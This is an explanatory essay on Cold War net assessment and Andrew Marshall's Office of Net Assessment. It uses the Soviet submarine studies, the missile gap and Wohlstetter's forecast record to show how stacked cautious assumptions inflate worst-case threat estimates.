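# Net assessment and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment as a check on worst-case estimates

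## What net assessment is

Net assessment compares two rivals' military strengths and weaknesses as they would interact over time. "Net" has roughly its bookkeeping sense of what remains of one side's strength after the other side's is set against it. A threat assessment, the more familiar product of military intelligence, estimates a rival's forces and intentions but leaves out one's own forces. Net assessment is meant to diagnose a situation, not to prescribe a policy. The practice grew up in American defense planning during the Cold War and is most closely associated with the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall directed from 1973 to 2015.

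### One submarine fleet, two kinds of estimate

In a long war in Europe, the United States would have had to supply its troops and allies by sea across the Atlantic, which Soviet submarines could reach. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Sea Control Mission* (1977) put the Soviet attack submarine fleet, the largest in the world, at 231 boats. Of these, 125 belonged to the Northern Fleet, which had ice-free access to the open ocean all year. In one projection, the number of nuclear-powered boats across the whole force would grow from 84 to about 165 by 1985.

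An analyst who stops there has written an alarming threat assessment. Adding the American total of 75 attack submarines still leaves it little more than that, because the two totals are a poor guide to what would happen if the fleets fought.

The CIA's *The Role of Interdiction at Sea in Soviet Naval Strategy and Operations* (1978) counted 254 Soviet attack submarines, then took the further step of examining how many could sink merchant ships in the North Atlantic, and how often. Only 107 were long-range boats of the Northern Fleet, and about 60 percent of the fleet could put to sea in an emergency. Soviet planners wanted most of those to hunt Western missile submarines and aircraft carriers first. They thought they needed 80 to 100 nuclear boats for the missile submarines alone, but the Northern Fleet had only 53.

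Geography also limited how many submarines could attack shipping at once. A submarine leaving its base on the Kola Gulf had to pass NATO submarines, aircraft and mines in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and again on the way home to reload. The analysts assumed a 10 percent loss at each passage. The round trip to the shipping lanes took a nuclear submarine 22 days and a diesel one 54. With 25 days in port between patrols and 15 on station, a nuclear submarine would spend a quarter of a 120-day war in the shipping lanes, and a diesel submarine an eighth. Each torpedo fired had a 0.85 chance of working and, by a generous estimate, a 0.3 chance of hitting, or about one in four overall, so twenty torpedoes would disable about five ships.

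The analysts ran these figures through a computer model for three levels of Soviet effort:

| Soviet effort against shipping | Submarines sent | Merchant ships sunk or disabled in 120 days | Share of NATO-flag ships over 6,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diversion, the likely effort early in a war | 7 | 36 | 0.6% |
| All available long-range torpedo submarines except the best submarine hunters | 21 | 107 | 1.8% |
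| Every available long-range attack submarine | 64 | 274 | 4.7% |

The analysts deliberately chose inputs that favored the Soviet side. They assumed, for instance, that one hit always disabled a ship and that no submarine was lost while on station. When they also left the convoys undefended, the highest figure rose only to about 8 percent. One weakness of the model was that it treated merchant ships as interchangeable. A navy that could pick out the ships carrying tanks and ammunition would do more harm per torpedo, though the analysts doubted that Soviet submarines could find them. The analysts' reading of Soviet intentions also relied heavily on military writings from before 1971.

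An assessment that includes one's own forces can still reach a worrying conclusion. The Congressional Budget Office also took into account the barriers and SOSUS, a system of fixed underwater sensors in the Atlantic, and it cited a projection that 70 to 90 percent of the Soviet submarine force could be destroyed within three months. It still called the task "prodigious." Detection was uncertain, destroying the submarines would take time that more equipment could not much shorten, and the Navy had too few escorts. The two studies differ partly because the CIA examined what the Soviet fleet could achieve, while the Budget Office examined what the American fleet would need.

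### Three definitions

Neither study came from Marshall's office, but the CIA's calculation resembles the work the office specialized in. In a May 1973 memorandum, Marshall wrote that net assessments would differ from intelligence threat assessments because they would "include as inputs U.S. forces, programs, and policies." Thomas Skypek (2010) quotes that passage from the declassified file in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, along with two definitions by people who had worked for Marshall.

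The shorter definition, "the appraisal of military balances," comes from *Net Assessment* (1990) by Eliot Cohen, who was a military assistant to the office's director in the 1980s. A military balance is the relative strength of two sides in a given region or kind of warfare. Under this definition, the unit of work is a single balance. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate balances in Central Europe, at sea and in nuclear weapons, and a side could lead in one while it trailed in another. The definition leaves out how an appraisal differs from a count.

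Stephen Rosen, a civilian assistant in the office, called net assessment "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war." These establishments have staffs, budgets, training and habits, which a count of weapons leaves out, and they affect each other even in peacetime. By 1985, American naval officers expected the Soviet Union to keep its missile submarines close to home, under the ice, with much of the Northern Fleet guarding them. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) called this arrangement a "tribute" to American antisubmarine warfare. If that is right, American skill at finding submarines had drawn Soviet ships away from the Atlantic. An inventory of the Soviet fleet would not have shown this effect, because the number of submarines was the same wherever they sailed.

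Marshall had made a related point as early as 1966, when he argued in a paper that one can estimate a country's military power only relative to another country's. He cited the German attack of 1940 as proof that equal forces need not produce a stalemate. Skypek attributes the German success to new ways of using forces, but adds that the Allies, who had more forces overall, were outnumbered in the sector where the main breakthrough came. He also notes that the side with more forces has won most wars, so force counts still belong in an assessment alongside other factors.

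The core of Skypek's own definition is that net assessment is "comparative, diagnostic, and forward-looking." Comparative means that the analyst studies Blue and Red, the war-game names for one's own side and the rival, together. The analyst looks for an asymmetry, a difference that gives one side an advantage it can use, such as NATO's hold on the waters through which Soviet submarines had to pass.

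The word "diagnostic" goes back to Marshall, who listed four questions for a net assessment in April 1973: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what its underlying causes are. None of them is about what to buy. The Budget Office's paper went on to price a building program of nine frigates a year, at $7.2 billion over five years, which a net assessment in Marshall's sense would have left out.

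"Forward-looking" means that the assessment also covers the future, and Skypek has in mind scenarios of twenty to twenty-five years. The submarine contest shows why this is needed, since a net judgment that was sound in 1975 could mislead by 1985. Owen Cote's *The Third Battle* (2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American antisubmarine warfare, and the next decade one of "acoustic parity," when the American advantage in listening had gone. The Naval Submarine League's summary of his work, *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, reports his conclusion that the Navy had "effectively preempted" the Soviet submarine threat before the happy time began. The Budget Office was worried when it published its 1977 paper, during the happy time, but Cote wrote with hindsight.

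Net assessment has no settled definition. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained in 1973 that the concept was ill-defined, and when Skypek wrote there was still no textbook. People learned the work by apprenticeship. Paul Bracken (2006), a Yale professor with long experience of the practitioners, prefers to define net assessment by their perspectives and the skills that go with each.

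### Worst cases, inflated threats and mutual alarm

A worst-case estimate settles each uncertainty in the rival's favor. Planners make such estimates because underestimating an enemy may lose a war, while overestimating him usually only wastes money. A worst-case estimate can even reassure when its assumptions are stated openly. The CIA analysts wrote that their assumptions tended to "worst case" NATO's position, and this strengthened the finding because the losses still came out small. However, they had not settled every uncertainty in the Soviet Union's favor, and their highest figure would have risen by about half if they had assumed that the submarines took up position before the war began.

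Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. An official who had read the CIA's calculation in 1978 and then told Congress that Soviet submarines could cut the Atlantic supply line would have been inflating the threat, while one who said so in good faith, on the best evidence available, would only have been wrong. A worst-case estimate becomes threat inflation when someone drops the "worst-case" label and presents it as the likely case.

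The National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question, was Washington's most authoritative statement of what the evidence supported. Agreement could be hard to reach. The agencies could photograph and count Soviet submarines, but they had to infer Soviet plans for using them, and the CIA analysts acknowledged that their colleagues had "markedly different interpretations" of how many the Soviet Union would send against shipping.

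Overestimates can also do harm through the other side's reaction. A government that fears attack builds weapons or moves forces forward to protect itself. Its rival sees these preparations but cannot tell that they are defensive, so it prepares in turn, which seems to confirm the first government's suspicion. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. If both governments also reason from the worst case, each arms against a larger force than the other has.

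Both submarine studies touch on how one side's deployments affect the other's response. The Congressional Budget Office observed that the Soviet Union normally kept only three or four attack submarines in the Atlantic, and that sending out enough to threaten shipping would itself signal an attack. The CIA thought Soviet leaders understood this and would hold their submarines back in a crisis for fear of NATO's response. The U.S. Naval Institute article described a Soviet fleet deployed defensively to guard its own missile submarines, then argued that the United States must go on the offensive to deny the Soviet Union that refuge.

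### Marshall, his office and the question about it

Andrew Marshall was born in Detroit in 1921, earned a master's degree in economics at the University of Chicago and in 1949 joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that shaped much of early American nuclear strategy. He left in 1972 for the staff of the National Security Council, under Henry Kissinger. A Pentagon directive of December 1971 had already provided for an Office of Net Assessment, and on October 18, 1973 Marshall became its first director, under his friend and former RAND colleague James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2012), a biographical thesis written while Marshall was still director, counted eight presidents and twelve defense secretaries during his tenure. Marshall retired in January 2015, at 93, and died in 2019. In 2025 the Pentagon's leadership ordered the office closed.

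Looking at both sides together could make Soviet power seem smaller, as in the submarine case, but it could also reveal American weaknesses. President Eisenhower had a committee that ran yearly "net" evaluations of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. After reading its report of January 1956, he noted in his diary that the country would suffer "practically total economic collapse," with some 65 percent of the population in need of medical care. Marshall himself warned in a memorandum of August 1976, which Skypek found in an unpublished collection, that Soviet programs would erode America's ability to deter by threatening destruction in return. Looking back in 2000, Marshall did not claim that the office had produced higher or lower numbers. Among its main contributions, he named a better way of thinking about military balances and an intelligent choice of how to measure the United States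 against the Soviet Union.

Secrecy limits any answer. According to Skypek, most of the writing on net assessment consists of primary sources, many of which remain classified. Marshall described *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 1992), a study of how new technology changes warfare, as the office's best-known assessment. It was secret when the office circulated it and is now public, but it dates from July 1992, half a year after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. For the Cold War assessments, outsiders often have only a summary, a covering memorandum or somebody's recollection. Claims of threat inflation are even harder to judge, because they depend on what evidence officials had at the time, and that evidence was also secret. The CIA's submarine calculation, for example, did not become public until 2017.

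Material that has become public has often come through Marshall's friends. Schutte credits two of Marshall's longtime associates, Barry Watts and Andrew May, with getting much of the early RAND material declassified, and thanks Marshall for opening papers that only a trusted circle had seen before. He describes that circle as intensely loyal and protective of Marshall's reputation, and warns that the interviews he drew on are "subjective testimony, not objective evidence." Claims about the office's influence call for the same caution. Skypek reports that its major assessments of 1977 to 1979 shaped the Pentagon's view of the nuclear balance and contributed to President Carter's nuclear targeting directive of 1980, but his source is an e-mail from Watts, who had joined the office in 1978.

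## How cautious assumptions add up to a worst-case estimate

An estimate of a rival's forces can end up far too high without anyone meaning to exaggerate. Intelligence agencies produce threat assessments, which describe the rival's forces without comparing them with one's own. Analysts expect more blame for missing a threat than for overstating one, which gives them a reason to raise the top of the range they report. Military planners then ask for the top of the range because their forces would have to cope with it. That figure becomes the one a building program has to meet, and people stop discussing the middle of the range.

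Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, planned nuclear forces partly in this way. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes early calculations that used the high and low limits of the estimates to work out the retaliatory force the country would need over the next five years. The forecasts sent to Congress added a further margin. According to Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the secretary gave an assurance that the high end of his range exceeded the highest figure in the National Intelligence Estimates.

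In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, McNamara argued that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" about the enemy's intentions as well as his capabilities. To deter an attack, the United States had to be able to absorb a full-scale attack and still destroy the attacker's society. He believed that the Soviet Union was not trying to acquire the means to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because American forces would be kept strong enough either way. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of them, if delivered, would kill over a third of the Soviet population. The extra weapons had to cover losses to a first strike and to Soviet defenses, so the number needed depended on how heavy planners assumed those losses would be.

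In the same speech, McNamara warned that such planning by both sides produces a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon," in a passage quoted in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. If the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down incoming warheads, he said, the Soviet Union would add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. *Time* quoted his remark about the "mad momentum" of nuclear weaponry and his call for talks with Moscow. He nevertheless continued to plan for the worst plausible case.

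### The arithmetic of stacked margins

McNamara's word "plausible" set a limit, but several plausible assumptions can combine into an implausible case. Suppose the threat is measured by the number of American missile silos a Soviet attack would destroy. That number is roughly the product of five factors: the number of Soviet missiles, the warheads on each, the share ready to fire, the share that work, and the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo.

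T = X₁ × X₂ × X₃ × X₄ × X₅

Analysts were unsure of several such factors at once. A declassified study held by the National Security Archive listed silo hardness, missile accuracy and weapon reliability among the variables for which estimates varied widely.

For the example, let the uncertainty about each factor be lognormal, which means that the factor's logarithm follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true value then has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 1.35 of the median, the value it is equally likely to exceed or fall below. (A share cannot exceed one, so the curve is only an approximation for some of the factors.) A cautious analyst sets each factor at its 90th percentile, the value it has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. On the bell curve that point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so each factor goes up by

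e^(1.28 × 0.3) ≈ 1.47

and the product of all five goes up by

e^(5 × 1.28 × 0.3) ≈ 6.8.

The analyst may believe that this is a 90th-percentile estimate of the threat, but it is far more extreme. If the factors are independent, high values of some will usually meet low values of others. The variances of the logarithms add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, and the true 90th percentile of the product is

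e^(1.28 × 0.3 × √5) ≈ 2.4

times the median. If the median estimate were 100 silos destroyed, the cautious analyst would report about 680, where a figure with a one-in-ten chance of being too low would be about 240. The stacked figure lies 1.28 × √5, or about 2.87, standard deviations above the middle, and the real number would exceed it about 0.2 percent of the time. The gap widens with every factor added, because the stacked margin grows with the number of factors and the true one only with its square root.

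Independence matters a good deal here. A Soviet missile program that was better run than analysts thought might have more missiles, and more reliable and accurate ones too. If every pair of logarithms has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation for the product becomes 0.3 × √(5 + 20ρ), and stacking is less misleading:

| Correlation between factors | True 90th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Chance that the threat exceeds the stacked figure |
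|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 10% |

The stacked figure is actually the 90th percentile only if the factors are perfectly correlated. Factors can also be negatively correlated, as when money spent on more missiles is not available for better ones, and the true 90th percentile is then below 2.4.

The example assumes that the five medians are correct. If they are too low, a stacked estimate may turn out about right by accident. By the same arithmetic, an analyst who makes an optimistic assumption each time will get an answer about 6.8 times too small.

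### The missile gap

The best-known American overestimate of the Cold War was the "missile gap." In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also serve as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). American intelligence agencies then estimated how many ICBMs Soviet factories could produce by 1961. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who claimed to have coined the phrase "missile gap," gave their estimate as about 150 in a comment published with Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974). John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. According to The American Prospect (1994), a National Intelligence Estimate of 1961 found four Soviet ICBMs in place, all on low alert at a test site, while the United States had 185.

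McNamara had taken office in January 1961 expecting to close the gap. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled finding within about a month that it was "exactly the reverse" of what people had understood, with some 6,000 American warheads against 300 Soviet ones. The American Prospect puts the American total that autumn at a little over 3,400 deliverable bombs, so he may have remembered too high a number, but the United States was far ahead by either count.

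The mistake was to treat a forecast of what the Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would build. From 1958 the agencies moved toward judging intentions. Alsop thought that by October 1960 about 70 percent of the analysts had stopped believing in a gap, partly because U-2 spy planes, which had seen only part of the country, had found no sign of mass deployment. But in a footnote to a 1960 estimate, reprinted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, writing that the Soviet Union clearly intended to gain military superiority and that a critical 24 months had begun. The 1957 figure was an honest error based on thin evidence, but anyone who knew in 1960 that the analysts were divided and still presented the gap as a fact was inflating the threat.

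Comparing American and Soviet forces would not have been enough to prevent the scare, because Alsop's alarm already rested on such a comparison. The American bombers and missiles presented no more than about 50 targets and had no warning system against missiles, so 150 Soviet ICBMs might have destroyed them all. The American forces were vulnerable, but the estimate of Soviet ICBMs was wrong.

Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, added that the gap concerned only one kind of missile. In the same years, American officials greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, and by 1963 that error roughly offset the one about ICBMs. The officials had assumed that Soviet leaders would give priority to targeting the United States. In a later estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, American officials recognized that Soviet long-range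 forces would be much stronger against Europe and Asia than against North America. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the inflated forecasts of the 1950s to the same habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American preferences. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also tried to make his ICBM program look bigger than it was.

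### Forecasts that ran low

By the early 1970s many arms control advocates saw the missile gap as typical. They believed that Washington regularly overestimated Soviet forces, built against the overestimate and so drove the arms race. Wohlstetter tested whether Washington did regularly overestimate. He went through the defense secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, including newly declassified figures, and collected the 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts that amounted to counting launchers already under construction.

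| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Average ratio of mid-range forecast to actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

In 42 of the 51 cases, the Soviet Union ended up with more weapons than the top of the forecast range. The ratios make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the totals include weapons that already existed when the forecast was made. When Wohlstetter looked only at the predicted additions, actual growth averaged three times the mid-range forecast for ICBMs and twice the mid-range forecast for submarine-launched missiles. The first ICBM forecast was fairly good. In February 1962 the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have 350 to 650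 ICBMs by mid-1967, and the actual number was about 570. Later ICBM forecasts were less accurate, even though satellites had made the evidence much better.

These figures don't fit well with the account of rising estimates that opened this section. The secretary's range included a margin above the intelligence agencies' highest number, and the actual number usually exceeded it anyway. Wohlstetter explained this partly by arguing that a publicly exposed error pushes estimators toward the opposite error. The agencies had been too slow to expect a Soviet ICBM test, and after Sputnik embarrassed them, they overcorrected. The missile gap then embarrassed them for estimating too high, which pushed them toward low estimates. Fear of blame is real, but whether it raises or lowers estimates depends on which mistake people remember.

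He also blamed the American idea that a country needed only a couple of hundred missiles, enough to destroy the enemy's cities. Around 1965 the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, and McNamara said publicly that there was no sign it wanted a force as large as America's. Officials had again assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did, and this time the assumption made the forecasts too low.

The CIA's own history of the period supports the main finding. According to it, forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s were too low by about as much as those of the previous decade had been too high, though the error was a much smaller share of the force, which had grown much larger by then. But the 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be, because many of them cover the same few forces in successive years. One mistaken belief about Soviet plans could make dozens of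 them wrong.

### The replies

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms control analysts, accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man, since nobody serious believed that the United States "invariably" overestimated. Their better objection was that he had counted only vehicles. The danger from Soviet ICBMs also depended on their accuracy and on MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets, and there the Pentagon had been too pessimistic. In 1970 it warned that the first Soviet MIRVs might arrive by mid-1971, but in 1974 the Soviet Union was still testing them. In the five-factor example, an estimate that is low on the first factor and high on the second may be right, high or low overall. Halperin and Stone also pointed out that officials choose which parts of a secret estimate to disclose, so they can make a small threat look large to the public regardless of what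 is in the full estimate.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was friendlier to Wohlstetter, cited the largest overestimate. As he remembered it, the United States had once expected the Soviet Union to have about 2,000 long-range ABM interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. The forecast had helped to justify putting MIRVs on American missiles, so that enough warheads would get past the defenses. But Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable when it was made, and that Soviet leaders dropped the system because MIRVs would have overwhelmed it. If he was right, the forecast failed because of the American response to it, which an estimate that leaves out American programs cannot take into account.

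Alsop thought Wohlstetter had passed over the real issue, which was how large a chance of national destruction a country should accept. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and he wanted the same rule for the few intelligence questions on which a mistake could be fatal. This is the best case for planning against the worst, but it is an argument about what to buy. An insurer needs to know how likely a fire is, and an estimate built from one cautious assumption on top of another hides the likelihood. Alsop himself misjudged it when he treated the 30 percent of analysts who still feared a gap in 1960 as a 30 percent chance of national destruction, since even a real gap would not have made a Soviet attack certain.

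Paul C. Warnke, another former defense official, did not dispute the counts. His grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019) that Warnke's 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill" called competing for nuclear advantage senseless whoever was ahead. The article proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programs and see whether Moscow did the same. Wohlstetter denied that overestimates had to produce an arms race. McNamara had argued against a heavy ABM system because the Soviet Union could build enough missiles to defeat it, so a larger expected threat had led to less spending. Wohlstetter's criticism helped prompt the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts wrote a rival estimate of Soviet aims.

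### Correcting in both directions

A check on worst-case estimates has to correct forecasts item by item, because within the same decade American officials greatly underestimated Soviet launchers and greatly overestimated Soviet missile defenses. An official who had learned from the missile gap to halve the Pentagon's numbers would have cut ICBM forecasts that already averaged two-thirds of the actual number to one-third. Correcting each item requires somebody to keep the old forecasts and compare them with what the rival later built. Wohlstetter found no sign that the Pentagon had learned from its record in this way, and in 1974 he warned his readers against swinging from understatement to the opposite extreme.

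## How a net assessment is made

One way to correct a forecast item by item is to ask what each Soviet weapon could do against the American forces it would meet. The main sources on the steps of a net assessment are Marshall's own papers and people who worked for him or studied his office. Skypek, following Cohen, describes four parts (trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios) and says they can come in any order. Analysts choose what to compare before they begin these parts, and write a diagnosis after they finish them.

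Before the office existed, Marshall (1966) wrote in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* that a serious estimate needs a description of each side's forces, now and in the future, and a method of calculating how they would fare against each other in specified contingencies. A contingency means a particular war in a particular place, with an account of how it began. Yearbooks already listed divisions, ships and defense budgets. Marshall found these lists useful, but anyone who drew a conclusion from them was relying on an unstated guess about how the battles would go.

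### Choosing what to compare

An assessment can cover a region, such as Central Europe, or a function, such as war at sea. In 1973 a government study proposed that the president or his national security adviser pick the subjects, according to the notes to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. In March of that year, Marshall (1973) told Kissinger in *Program for National Net Assessment* that efforts to start a national process had been stalled since the previous fall. The first subject was ground forces. In *NSSM 186*, which ordered that study, Kissinger asked for the costs and performance of comparable American and Soviet units, what determined them, and any trends.

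The choice of subject affects the answer because military power depends on where the fighting takes place. In 1966 Marshall described an attempt to draw lines on a map of Asia through the places where a country's transport could keep a given number of units supplied. The points where the United States and China could supply equal numbers of units were rather far inside the continent, even in country as difficult as India's northern border. That went against the common view that China had the advantage there, though the lines measured only supply, not how well the units would fight.

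Marshall even doubted that countries can be ranked by power the way people can be ranked by height. Suppose A is a naval power, B depends on overseas trade, and C is a self-sufficient inland country. A could defeat B by cutting off its trade, and B could defeat C on land, but A might have no way to reach C.

A rival will look strong in an assessment of a region next to its bases and weak in an assessment of a region across an ocean. Both findings may be correct. But if officials ask only about the regions that already worry them, the assessments taken together will tend to overstate the threat, even when each one is sound.

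### Trends and ways of fighting

To assess trends, the analyst gathers many years of figures on weapons purchases and military spending and works out the direction and pace of change. Bracken pointed out in 2006 that small yearly increases had taken the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years.

Trends can also limit an estimate. Marshall observed in 1966 that a major power can use only a small part of its military budget in any year to change the direction of its program, because most of the budget goes to earlier commitments and fixed costs. A worst-case estimate that assumes a wholly new Soviet force within two years is therefore hard to defend. The limit weakens with time, and Marshall thought that forecasting beyond four or five years required an understanding of military organizations that nobody yet had. Skypek's scenarios extend much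 further ahead, so they can only show what might happen. An official who reads one as a forecast may be badly wrong in either direction.

The next step is to work out how each side would use its forces. In a memorandum on the nature and scope of net assessments, which Skypek dates to April 1973, Marshall asked for "a careful comparison" that included operational doctrine, training and supply. He also wanted it to cover how each side designed and bought its equipment, and how that affected cost and delivery times. The result should be a judgment about how much of each side's strength on paper it could use in a fight.

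Most calculations of the time assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall thought this unlikely, and wanted estimates to allow for ordinary "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning." Much later, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution*, he said that the countries that did well early in a war were the ones that had worked out how to use their forces and had reorganized and trained accordingly. Allowing for this raises the estimated strength of a well-prepared rival with few weapons and lowers that of a badly prepared rival with many.

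Missing information at this step can badly distort an assessment. In the 1950s, according to Bracken, the engines of the Soviet Union's Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the planes could have crossed the Arctic to the United States. Only a handful of intelligence officials knew, and secrecy rules kept them from telling the analysts at RAND, whose estimates of a Soviet nuclear attack were much too high. Bracken gives no figures for the error, but he says neither the analysts nor their readers in the Pentagon had any reason to suspect that something was missing.

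Information about one's own side can be just as hard to get. Skypek reports Cohen's view that the American armed services were not always eager to give a civilian office material critical of their readiness. An assessor who believes the services' favorable reports about themselves will underestimate the rival's relative strength. The opposite can happen when a service is asking for money and has reason to dwell on its weaknesses.

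### What organizations do with their means

Marshall thought that most attempts to explain Soviet forces wrongly assumed that a united leadership chose a doctrine and then bought weapons to fit it. He and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had traced the growth of Soviet forces from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s, and he reported in 1966 that the usual explanations were "substantially in error."

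Published Soviet debate about doctrine did not coincide with changes in Soviet forces. Under Stalin, military journals had little new to say about doctrine, but the Soviet Union started its atomic weapons and missile programs and began to stress air defense. In the mid-1950s there was plenty of debate about doctrine and very little change in the forces. Marshall also warned against assuming that every published opinion was the writer's own conviction. A tank marshal who argued against spending on rockets, for example, was probably speaking for the tank forces.

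Marshall wanted to study armies as economists had begun to study business firms. Leaders of a large organization usually choose among a few options that lower levels have prepared, and may accept the first one that seems good enough. They avoid highly uncertain problems. They also learn too much from a single good or bad experience, which is how Wohlstetter explained the American forecasters' swing from high estimates to low ones. Soviet leaders therefore would not spend every ruble on the weapon that most threatened the United States.

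According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Loftus and Marshall's conclusions about Soviet habits shaped Schlesinger's thinking. After the German invasion, Soviet leaders were inclined to spend heavily on defending their territory from the air and on nuclear weapons for nearby theaters of war. Air defense was a separate service with a leading position in the military. The Ground Forces, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, did not share the American Air Force's interest in striking another continent.

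This fits the errors of the missile gap years, when American officials expected too many intercontinental missiles and too few aimed at Europe. However, the studies ran through the early 1960s, so they explained that pattern after it had appeared. Marshall admitted that there were not yet good models of military decision-making. At that stage, his argument worked better as a criticism of other people's forecasts than as a basis for new ones.

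Organizational habits can also push an estimate up. Bracken writes that Soviet weapons design bureaus with political influence or prestige got more than their share of the money. An analyst who expected Moscow to drop a wasteful program might be surprised to see it grow. The extra weapons would be real, but a worried observer might wrongly see a careful plan behind them.

### Asymmetries, scenarios and the diagnosis

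Military planners tend to match a rival's forces type for type, a habit Marshall called the "symmetry syndrome". If the opponent buys bombers, planners add bombers, though better air defenses might be more useful. Matching lets them avoid the difficult question of who would win. Net assessment is meant to break this habit by looking for asymmetries in the two sides' positions and ways of fighting as well as their forces.

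Marshall's best illustration was a 1958 arms control conference on surprise attack. Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates insisted that no attack could begin without moving ground forces forward. Each side tried to persuade the other. Marshall thought the West should have offered to let Soviet inspectors watch the ground forces in Western Europe in exchange for letting Western inspectors watch Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this trade because negotiators expected an agreement to treat both sides alike.

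In an April 1972 report for the Air Force, declassified in 2010, Marshall considered how such differences could help the United States compete. The summary, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), assumes an extended arms race with the Soviet Union. It argues that the United States should assess the nature of that contest, clarify its own goals and become a strong competitor. *The Competitive Strategies Concept*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that promoted the approach, identifies advanced technology and a productive economy as the advantages Marshall had in mind. An analyst who looks for such advantages may find that a rival is less formidable than its forces suggest, but may also find an American weakness that a count of weapons would miss.

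Analysts then test this picture with scenarios and war games. Skypek describes the usual game as having a Red team, a Blue team and a Control team that umpires. The trends and asymmetries set the starting position, and the players' moves show how each side might see the other and where the analyst's expectations fail. A good game can expose mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks as one does.

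But games have a bias of their own. RAND ran one called SAFE, in which Red and Blue players planned forces under budget limits. Marshall noticed that the players were too efficient. They got rid of obsolete weapons quickly and put far more of their budgets into research and new equipment than real governments did. An analyst who treats Red's forces in such a game as a forecast may produce an unlabeled worst-case estimate.

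Scenarios also need weights. Marshall suggested weighting each one by how likely it was and how much it mattered to do well in it, and he accepted that both were subjective. If a force fails in one scenario out of ten, that may be serious or trivial depending on the weights, so an official who reports only the failure leaves out how much it matters.

The last step is to write the diagnosis. Skypek's outline for a diagnosis includes the main asymmetries and opportunities, the effect of other countries and alliances, and the questions that need more work, but leaves out recommendations. An author who is not asking for a weapon has less reason to choose the highest estimate in a range, although readers defending budgets can still pick the finding that suits them.

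### The Navy's assessment of 1974

Marshall applied these ideas when he commented on an early Navy assessment comparing the American and Soviet fleets. He sent his comments to Rear Admiral Harry Train on February 7, 1974 (Department of Defense, *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*, 1974). The naval balance mattered because Schlesinger thought about defense in terms of three main balances: nuclear forces, Central Europe and the sea.

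The comments suggest that the Navy's paper argued that the American fleet had declined relative to the Soviet one, and that planned programs would correct this. Marshall called the message "essentially correct" but the measures "still rather crude." He warned that anyone moderately well informed could attack the measures and partly discredit the paper. The last column below gives the likely effect of each correction, which Marshall stated outright only for antisubmarine forces.

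| What the Navy compared | Marshall's objection | Which side the correction favors |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive ships and aircraft, one for one | It counted an aircraft carrier as equal to one Soviet missile ship or missile-carrying bomber | United States |
| The same count | It left out submarines armed with torpedoes | Soviet Union, which had more attack submarines |
| Offensive weapons | It equated American guided bombs and a small first-generation missile with second-generation Soviet missiles | Soviet Union |
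| Antisubmarine forces | It ignored differences in quality | United States |
| Soviet bombers against American ships | Such studies usually ignored land-based fighters and allied forces | United States |
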